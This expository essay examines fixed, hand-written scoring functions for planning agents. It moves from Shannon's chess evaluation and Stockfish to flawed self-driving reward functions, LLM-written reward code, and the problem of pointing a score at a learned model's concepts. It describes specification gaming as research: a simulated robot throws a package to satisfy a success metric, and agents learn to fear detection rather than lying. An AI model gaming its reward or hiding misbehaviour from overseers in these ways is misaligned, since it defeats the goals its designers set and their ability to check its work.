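# Hand-Written Evaluators That Score an Agent's Plans Without Understanding Them

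## Planner, world model and evaluator

A planning agent is a program or robot that considers possible courses of action before acting, so it needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. In one of the oldest designs, people write a short, fixed piece of code in advance to score the plans. The code takes a few numbers describing where a plan would lead and returns a score, but nothing in it represents what the plan is about. Chess programs chose their moves this way for decades. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, don't yet know whether the same design could steer a much more capable agent towards something as broad as human welfare.

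The design has three parts. A planner proposes courses of action and keeps or drops them according to their scores. A world model, which most modern agents learn from experience, predicts the outcome of each course of action. An evaluator takes a plan, or its predicted outcome, and returns a number. In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, the roboticists Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) describe how the parts work together. The system compares action sequences, selects the one that scores best and executes only its first step. It then observes the world again and makes a new plan if the step did not have the expected effect.

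One of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's household examples is putting a box of sugar away in a pantry. Suppose the evaluator gives 10 points if the box ends up on the shelf and subtracts 1 for every minute spent. The planner first proposes setting the box down in front of the pantry and then opening the door. The world model predicts that the door will hit the box and stay shut, leaving the sugar on the floor after five minutes, so the score is −5. The planner then proposes opening the door before fetching the box. The world model predicts that the sugar will be on the shelf after three minutes, so the score is 7 and the robot starts on this plan. The evaluator uses only the box's final location and the time spent, while all the knowledge about how doors and boxes behave is in the world model. Someone who wanted the pantry emptied instead could replace the evaluator and keep the same world model.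 Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez count the world model's independence from any particular goal among the advantages of separating the two.

### Shannon's chess score

The classic hand-written evaluator comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position P from White's side like this:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

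The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is 1 when White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Shannon called the two small coefficients rough estimates and offered the formula as an illustration, to which a programmer would add more terms.

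In an invented chess position, material is level and Black has one isolated pawn, guarded by a bishop. White is choosing between taking that pawn with the queen and moving a knight to a better square. The program computes the board after each move and scores it by counting its features.

| | Queen takes pawn | Knight moves |
|---|---|---|
| Material | +1 | 0 |
| Black's isolated pawn | 0 | +0.5 |
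| Mobility | 0.1 × (36 − 30) = +0.6 | 0.1 × (34 − 31) = +0.3 |
| Score | +1.6 | +0.8 |

The formula ranks the capture first, but it is a terrible move because the bishop then takes the queen. The formula has no term for the bishop's attack on that square, and it counts the queen as 9 because the queen is still on the board.

A program that looks one reply further ranks the moves correctly with the same formula. It lists Black's legal replies, including the bishop's capture of the queen, and scores the resulting positions. After the capture, White is down a queen and up a pawn, which makes −8. If White has 22 moves left to Black's 33, mobility brings the total to −9.1. Suppose Black's best reply to the knight move leaves White at +0.4. Shannon's program assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score and that White should pick the move whose worst case is highest, so it moves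 the knight. The attack on the queen affects this choice only through the lower score after the capture.

Shannon warned that the score means nothing halfway through an exchange of pieces, and he proposed a second rule to decide when the search should stop. The rule returns 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if attackers outnumber defenders, or if there is a check on the board. The program keeps looking ahead until the rule returns 0, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The rule accounts for attacks only by comparing the values and numbers of pieces. The appendix to Shannon's paper also lists attacks on the squares around the king among the terms that the score might include, but adding this term would only give the formula one more thing to count. The search would still miss an attack that takes fifteen moves to build if the attack changed none of the counts within the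 search's range. A planner looking for high scores will also find the positions that the formula scores too highly.

### Why chess suits the method

A chess position can be written as a list of 64 numbers, one for each square. Each number records one of 13 states, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour, so the evaluator needs no perception and can't misidentify a piece. The rules are known and complete, so a few subroutines for listing and making moves can serve as an error-free world model. The game also has a definite end. Shannon chose chess partly because the problem is "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal, checkmate.

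A chess machine doesn't have time to search to the end of the game. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves a turn and games of about 40 moves a side, and estimated that some 10^120 continuations were possible from the opening position. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The formula substitutes for the checkmates that the search cannot reach, and it works because centuries of play have taught people that the side with more material usually wins. Shannon gave such maxims only "a kind of statistical validity" and thought that each of them probably had counterexamples.

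Even in chess, programmers have since found something better than a hand-written formula. Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the computer championships, long scored positions with a much larger formula of Shannon's type. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network trained on millions of examples to score positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported gains of about 90 Elo points in test games, enough to take about 63% of the game points against the old version. By July 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, the program used it only in lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it lost roughly 2 Elo points, according to *Remove classical evaluation*, the note to that code change. Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it. According to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*,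 the old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. The network in Stockfish 19, from September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions.

The developers used a network to replace the hand-written estimate of who is winning. The rules of the game, including the test for checkmate, are still hand-written.

### Scoring before and after the event

Shannon's formula scores positions that have not happened yet. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, usually splits scoring between two functions. The reward function, a fixed rule, gives a score after something has happened. In chess, it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. That score comes too late to help the agent choose its twelfth move, so the agent also learns a value function, which estimates the reward that a position or plan will eventually bring.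 The planner uses this estimate while deciding what to do. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2026) describes an agent of this sort, modeled on the brain, in which people write the reward function as source code, while the value function starts out random and improves as the rewards come in.

Shannon's formula estimates how things will turn out, as a value function does, but people wrote it, as they would a reward function. A hand-written evaluator can therefore be used either inside the planning loop or as a reward function, and the difficulties differ. Inside the planning loop, it scores predicted futures and can stop a bad plan before the agent acts on it, but the world model has to produce predictions in a form that the code can read. As a reward function, it only has to read what really happened. The agent then judges new plans using an estimate learned from past rewards,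 and that estimate may have generalised wrongly. If designers penalise an agent whenever they catch it lying, the record of penalties fits "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" equally well, to adapt an example from Byrnes.

In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks why anyone who had captured the desired motivation perfectly in code would use rewards, since they could delete the learning and put the code straight into the planner. That seems right when the planner can search far enough ahead. Code can detect checkmate perfectly, but a chess program can't search from the opening to the end of the game, so with only that code it would have no basis for choosing one opening move over another.

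### What "hand-written" and "without understanding" mean

An evaluator is hand-written if people chose its inputs and how to combine them, and wrote both choices into code that the agent's experience does not change. People may still tune the coefficients by experiment, as Shannon recommended and as Stockfish's developers did with their old formula over a great many test games, but a person decided that mobility should count. Shannon also imagined a higher-level program that would change the terms and coefficients based on the results of past games. An evaluator controlled by that program would no longer be hand-written in this sense.

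Saying that an evaluator scores plans "without understanding" them mainly means that it takes only a few numbers as input. Any two plans with the same numbers get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10^43 possible chess positions, and his formula reduces each to ten differences. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater discussed Shannon's proposal and observed that a skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and that programmers would have to reduce them to their simplest form.

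The code also contains no concept of the goal. Shannon accounted for checkmate by giving the king a value of 200, so the formula treats losing the game as losing a very valuable piece. He remarked that any figure larger than all the other terms combined would do.

Such a score can still be accurate. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes an exact evaluator for it that represents nothing about strategy. The pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and if every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose to correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is losing. A machine using this rule needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly. Chess has no known rule of this kind,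 and Shannon thought it probably never would.

### Reasons for wanting a simple evaluator

People can read a hand-written evaluator. Anyone can see from Shannon's formula that two bishops outweigh a rook, and he noted that changing a few coefficients would change the machine's style of play. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue similarly that if a robot has separate models of the world and of reward, the parts of those models have clear meanings, which makes it easier to explain why the robot chose an action. But hand-written evaluators are not always simple, and Stockfish's had grown to roughly a quarter of the program's code. People also can't tell from reading an evaluator what a planner will do with it. Shannon pointed out that the designer could in principle work out every move the machine would make, but in practice would never have the time.

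A second attraction is that a fixed rule can score outcomes before the agent has learned anything. The agent needs some way to compare outcomes from the start. A value function that starts out random cannot provide that comparison, and a world model that starts out empty has no concept of honesty or harm that designers could use in the scoring.

The third reason, which has the most to do with safety, is that an evaluator clever enough to understand the plans could also understand what people want without sharing their goals. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they had meant people to eat their children. People would understand what the aliens intended and still refuse. An evaluator that understood this much would need the right goals of its own before anyone could trust its scores,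 and giving a machine the right goals is the problem developers were trying to solve in the first place. Byrnes observes that if they already had a machine that sincerely adopted their intentions, they could just tell it what they wanted.

One objection is that today's chatbots seem to grasp what people mean and mostly act on it. Byrnes accepts much of this, but he attributes it to their having learned by imitating people and expects it not to carry over to agents that learn mainly from rewards. If he is wrong, developers may be able to use a learned evaluator whose goals are good enough, which would greatly weaken the third reason but not the other two.

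### Open-ended goals

An open-ended goal is one that an agent can meet in countless ways and for which no short test can detect success. The second condition matters more. Chess can also be won in countless ways, but a few lines of code can detect any win, and no such code exists for human welfare. Byrnes imagines a team whose intentions fill a 700-page book on what it means for an AI to act ethically, and he thinks nobody has any idea how to turn the book into code that issues a reward.

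Researchers have tended to look for a related goal that has a short test. In one proposal, AI safety via debate, two copies of a system argue opposite sides of a question. Nobody can write a rule that rewards the right answer without knowing it, but "+1 for winning the debate" is easy to write. Proponents hope the debater arguing for the true answer will tend to win, but that claim needs a separate defense. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that the choice of reward functions deserves its own research field.

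The lack of a test also makes it harder to improve a rough first draft. Stockfish's developers played 300,000 test games before they deleted their old evaluation. Because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, they could measure how much it still added to the engine's strength, to within about one Elo point. Someone who wrote two scores for human welfare would have no such results with which to compare them.

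## How well people write scores by hand: self-driving cars

Driving is harder to score by hand than chess but easier than human welfare. No short test can determine whether someone has driven well, but a driving simulator already stores speed, distance and collisions as named variables. A designer can use these directly, whereas someone writing a score for honesty would first need a way for code to detect it. The designer still has to choose what to count and how much weight to give each thing. Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning make these choices when they write a reward function, and they have often made them badly.

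### Nineteen published reward functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 research papers. Thirteen were all the papers on the subject they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that specialise in self-driving. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function and related settings, such as when a trip ends.

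The team devised eight checks. A function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. The totals differ because the team could not apply every check to every paper.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Functions or papers showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A worse trip outscores a clearly better one | 7 of 9 |
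| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained car misbehaves because misbehaving pays | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters has no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the function until the car drove well | 8 of 8 |
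| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the setup | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping gives extra points for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight ahead. Designers use it because, as in chess, much of what matters becomes clear only at the end. But rewarding such behaviour can sometimes do harm. One function subtracted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Optimising hard for such a stand-in can make the driving worse overall, an example of Goodhart's law. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

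Knox and colleagues listed what a driving score should cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They judged that each of the ten functions left out at least one of these, though they call this judgment highly subjective. A car that earns points for progress and loses none for discomfort may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

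### What a crash penalty implies

The most alarming results came from comparing driving with staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a crash, which ends the trip, and gives 0 to a car that stays parked. On a 10-kilometre trip, arriving safely scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, so staying parked scores higher than a certain crash. But if the car crashes on one trip in 20, the 19 safe trips score 190 and the crash scores −95. The total is 95, so driving scores higher than staying parked.

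The car earns one point per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, so it breaks even at one crash per 100 kilometres. If it crashes less often than that, it scores more by driving than by staying parked. The break-even distance in a function of this kind is always the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so a designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could drive a million kilometres per crash would have to set the penalty at a million points. On a long enough trip, driving outscores parking even when a crash is certain. A car that crashes halfway through a 300-kilometre trip scores 150 − 100 = 50, while a parked car scores 0.

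Knox and colleagues made both comparisons for the nine functions on which they had enough information. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. The team also calculated each function's break-even distance and compared it with police-reported crash rates in the United States. As a rough lower limit on what society accepts, they used the estimated crash rate of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, which is 37 times the rate for that age group as a whole. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, or about 74,000 times as often as the whole age group, before parking scored higher than driving.

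One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also counts all points equally no matter when they come, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards. In a function like the invented one, discounting would shrink the penalty for a late crash and make driving look even better.

Designers do have a reason to keep the penalty small. An agent that has barely started learning crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to move, and then never get any practice. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, because the penalty that helps an agent learn depends on how well it currently drives, whereas people will accept the same crash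 rate regardless of the agent's skill.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving, found no comprehensive way to check a reward function apart from these eight checks. It says some of them, such as checking whether the function unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, are impractical to carry out by hand in real traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how closely a function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, but the result is unreliable if people misreport their preferences.

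### Tuning by trial and error

Large mistakes in a reward function can go unnoticed because of how researchers write it. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained car drove acceptably. This catches gross misbehaviour that shows up during testing. But it may also fit the function to one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown results under any other.

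Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards by trial and error. They recruited 30 people, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. All had used or researched reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

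The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A simple correct answer was 0, 0, 1 and 1, which rewards the agent exactly when it isn't hungry, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added shaping, and 53% submitted rewards under which the best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 30 functions, 25 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 also worked when they were in opposite corners.

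One participant submitted −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With these values, an agent that keeps drinking at the water gets about half a point per step without ever eating. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of reaching it before becoming thirsty and having to turn back, so staying at the water has a higher expected score. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

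Booth and colleagues trace most such errors to experts ranking the four conditions by how good each one was and then assigning numbers to match, which happened in 83% of the sessions. A learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so it may collect more reward by staying in a mediocre condition indefinitely than by working to reach a good one. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything like this.

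The researchers also tested whether the experts had fitted their numbers to a particular algorithm. For each of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, they retrained agents on every function the person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a function that, with at least one of the algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. With an algorithm called DDQN, one discarded function kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps out of a million, while the submitted one kept it fed for about 1,000.

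Such mismatches are hard to avoid, because a function's success depends heavily on the algorithm that learns from it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by the results. Changing one setting of the learning algorithm, such as how steeply it discounts later rewards, reshuffled the ranking almost completely. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

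These results come from a single toy task, and experienced engineers might do better than students who had an hour. But engineers also face harder tasks than choosing four numbers, and they seem to work in much the same way. In a separate survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

One response is for the agent to treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of taking it literally, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design*. The agent infers which goals could have led someone to write that function for the training environment, and it plans cautiously when it meets something new. Booth and colleagues see support for this approach in their results, since many of the functions worked in some layouts and failed in others. This approach loses some of the simplicity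 that made a hand-written score attractive, because the agent acts on its own interpretation of the code.

### Tasks that no such score can express

In Hungry Thirsty, a correct reward function existed, but the experts missed it. Some tasks have no correct reward function of the standard form, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events, and under each definition they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

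Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a robot alternates between two rooms and switches the light on or off at each visit. Its owner wants one room lit and the other dark, and doesn't mind which. Over the whole run, the robot earns *a* points for switching the light on in the left room or *b* for switching it off. In the right room, it earns *c* for on or *d* for off.

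| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Off | On | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| On | On | No | *a* + *c* |
| Off | Off | No | *b* + *d* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable routines scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second, which is impossible whatever numbers the owner picks.

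An owner could reward just one of the acceptable routines, say by setting *a* and *d* to 1 and *b* and *c* to 0. The robot would then light the left room and darken the right, and the owner would be satisfied. But if the left bulb failed, the owner would want the right room lit, while the function would still reward darkening it, so both rooms would be dark. A function that also took the state of the other room's light as input would solve the problem by giving a point whenever the two lights differ. No choice of weights can make up for that missing input.

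Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward can express in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves for rewards that score the acceptable ones highest.

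This requires a complete model of a finite environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and designers of self-driving cars have neither. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for other kinds of task, including those with several objectives or a particular attitude to risk, both of which apply to driving.

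The theorem doesn't excuse the published driving functions, though. A larger crash penalty would have stopped them from ranking a crash above parking.

### Reward code written by language models

If people write scores poorly, perhaps a language model can write them instead. Its code is still a short, fixed rule that people can read, even though no person chose its terms. In the best-known such system, Eureka (2023), a language model reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes a batch of candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each candidate, and the model revises the best ones using statistics from the training runs. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that Eureka's functions beat human-designed ones on 24 of 29 tasks.

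Those statistics can hide what the agent is doing. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Trained on Eureka's code, the robot threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the success rate looked fine, and the language model could not tell from the statistics that the delivery had gone wrong.

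Lee and colleagues' system uses GPT-5, which can interpret video. The model splits the instructions into subtasks and writes four to eight candidate reward functions. It then reviews recordings of the robots trained on them, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, describes what went wrong and rewrites the code, for five rounds in all. On 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, both this system and Eureka had higher success rates than the human-written rewards. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged that the new system's robots followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's on the humanoid tasks.

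Without feedback from training, language models make some of the same mistakes as Booth and colleagues' experts. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write bonus rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent must find keys and open doors. On the first try, the model often misunderstood the variables it was given or wrote bonuses that piled up whether or not the agent finished the task. A bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ gives every state a value and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these bonuses add up to an amount fixed by the starting state, so the agent can't increase it by behaving differently. The model was not required to use this form, and in one easy world its bonuses cut the average success rate from 64%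 to 38%, though results varied widely between runs.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model the results of a short training run, along with warnings about likely faults, and let it revise its code up to three times. In one world, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time after the revisions. In another, success rose from 31.2% with the model's first attempt to 86.7% after revision. Much of the gain seems to come from the general warnings. When the model also got them before its first attempt, the benefit of revising varied by task and model, and none of six comparisons across three models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

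Later papers use more elaborate searches. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores a branching tree of possible revisions, but still needs many compute-intensive training runs. *R²E* (2026) assigns the model different roles so that some candidates are adventurous and others cautious, but leaves open how to decide when to stop searching.

Each of these systems also needs a way to tell whether a candidate worked. One of Wang and colleagues' warnings appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time, so someone must first define completion. On simulated running tasks, which have no pass-or-fail test, this warning produced false alarms and made the revisions worse. Lee and colleagues' system chooses between candidates using the model's assessment of the videos, so it doesn't need a coded test during the search. But people still write the instructions, and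 the quality of the finished code depends on a learned judge that no one can read line by line. For a self-driving car, a language model could calculate crash penalties in seconds, but someone would first have to tell it how many kilometres per crash to aim for.

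## Pointing a score at a learned concept

The driving functions took speed and collisions from simulators whose programmers had named every variable. An agent's learned world model has no such names, so anyone who writes a score for the agent has to decide which of the model's numbers the code should read.

### What an evaluator can read

Some of the available numbers are raw sensor readings, such as camera pixels or the signal from a chemical sensor. Others measure the agent's own condition, such as its battery level or its prediction error, the gap between the world model's predictions and the sensor readings that followed. The rest are latent variables, the unlabelled numbers inside the world model, which may represent things like a locked door or a person's mood.

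| Input | Does its meaning stay fixed as the agent learns? | How could the agent score well without meeting the goal? | Does it concern the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensors | Yes, until someone replaces the sensor | Hold a photograph in front of the camera | Only if the goal shows up in a reading |
| Own gauges | Yes | Face a blank wall to keep prediction error low | Only if the goal is the agent's upkeep or learning |
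| Latent variables | No | Choose a plan whose results the world model predicts wrongly | Often |

A rule that rewards an animal for eating sugar needs only a sensor. A few nerve cells connected to the tongue can detect sweetness regardless of what the animal has learned, though artificial sweeteners also trigger them. No such sensor exists for human flourishing, and although an agent that has read millions of books may have an excellent concept of it among its latent variables, the reward code has no way to locate that concept.

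A fixed circuit can miss even a simple danger. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. Genes can build a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that directly detects the knowledge that a spider is nearby and out of sight. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, the animal could end the unpleasantness by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain extends such circuits with learned predictors.

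### Why latent variables have no fixed meaning

Suppose a household robot's world model tracks three bags of sugar with two latent variables. The first is the number of bags on the pantry shelf, and the second is the number on the floor. The model's decoder, which turns latent variables into predicted sensor readings, produces an image with that many bags in each place. The evaluator returns the first variable as the score.

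A second robot learns from the same data but starts from different random numbers, and its two variables end up in the opposite order. Its decoder has adjusted to match, so the first variable sets how many bags it draws on the floor and the second sets how many it draws on the shelf. Both robots consider a careful plan, which leaves all three bags on the shelf, and a hasty one, which drops two.

| | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
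|---|---|---|
| Predicted picture, both robots | 3 on shelf, 0 on floor | 1 on shelf, 2 on floor |
| First robot's variables | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| First robot's score | 3 | 1 |
| Second robot's variables | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Second robot's score | 0 | 2 |

Both robots predict the same pictures, so camera footage could never show that either model was wrong. But the same line of code makes the first robot careful and causes the second to drop the sugar.

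The argument holds for any reversible re-encoding. Let z be the latent variables, T(z, *a*) their values after action *a*, and g(z) the sensor readings that the decoder predicts. A second model uses z′ = φ(z), where φ is any function that can be undone, and adjusts its other parts to match:

T′(z′, *a*) = φ(T(φ⁻¹(z′), *a*)) and g′(z′) = g(φ⁻¹(z′))

Each φ⁻¹ cancels a φ, so g′(T′(z′, *a*)) = g(T(z, *a*)), and the two models predict the same readings after every action. But a fixed score R returns R(z) in one model and R(φ(z)) in the other. In the sugar example, φ could also replace the two counts with their sum and difference. The careful plan would become (3, 3) and the hasty one (3, −1), and the evaluator would give both a score of 3.

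Training compares predictions with sensor readings, which alone gives no reason to prefer one encoding to another. Designers can rule out some encodings, for instance by penalising large values. But in an ordinary neural network, swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections never changes the output. The same problem applies to Yann LeCun's proposed fixed cost module, which scores a learned model's predictions.

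A designer could compute the score from the decoder's predicted pictures, whose format is fixed, but the score would then have all the weaknesses of a camera. The designer could instead freeze the world model, work out which variable represents the shelf and write the score for that variable, but this works only as long as the agent learns nothing new.

### The diamond maximiser

These difficulties can arise even when the goal, unlike "flourishing", has an exact definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, poses the problem of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given an unphysically large computer. Diamond here means carbon atoms that are each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus. The score is the total time that carbon atoms spend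 bonded in this way, but nobody knows how to write a program that would maximize it.

According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the programmers may be wrong about what the universe is ultimately made of, in which case a definition of diamond based on protons could fail. Even if their physics is right, they may not know how the agent's world model represents a diamond.

Representation is an especially serious problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor readings. People know the format of each program's output but nothing about its internal workings. One program that predicts well might simulate atoms, while another might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count diamonds using the second program, the scoring code would have to find the civilisation and decode its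 thoughts.

Designers could insist on a format they understand. In Arbital's example, the model records each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A few lines of code can then compute the score by counting the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. But if an update to the model made 6 the code for nitrogen, the evaluator would count nitrogen atoms bonded to four other nitrogen atoms, find none, and give every plan a zero.

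Forbidding such updates causes a different failure. Suppose the agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them in 1900, but its instruments detect nuclear physics. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in the real one.

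Arbital expects trouble well before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. Each change of model can also raise questions that the original goal didn't answer. When an agent first learns about neutrons, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. If the goal involves people, these questions become moral, such as whether a chimpanzee has enough of the relevant mental abilities to count.

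Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the article that the difficulty comes from using diamonds as the example. He argued that because diamonds are so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model of the world, which he thinks obviously won't work for real goals. If an agent learned from its observations what a "programmer" was, the same learning could revise the concept when the agent's model of physics changed. This is a good argument for learning the goal, but Christiano concedes that writing the score directly over the model's variables will fail.

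### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Scoring only sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because their format doesn't change. De Blanc rejected that option because designers care about the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for it.

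De Blanc's method keeps the old score U and adds a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. The map sends each new state to the old state it most resembles, or to a probability distribution over several old states. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and applying U.

To find φ, the method also builds a map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other most accurately. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. A translated state should also predict the same sensor readings as the original. The method measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and minimises the total. Because it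 ignores how either model labels its states, it could recover the swap in the sugar example by comparing the predicted pictures.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a four-cell corridor. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end with its old counterpart, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand cell therefore scored 1 and the others 0, as they should. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the middle cell would have scored 0.503, so the agent would have counted standing there as about half a success.

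The method works only for models with a finite list of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. It would take far too much computation for a large model, and even in the corridor the search sometimes settled on a worse answer. De Blanc called it ad hoc and hoped others would improve on it. The method also needs a first model that people understood well enough to score, and a large model learned from experience isn't one.

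### The pointers problem

The concepts that matter for human welfare are in people's heads to begin with. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own world models. People care about friends and trees, which their brains infer from light and sound. They want others, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Someone might even care about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to each of these variables, if anything does.

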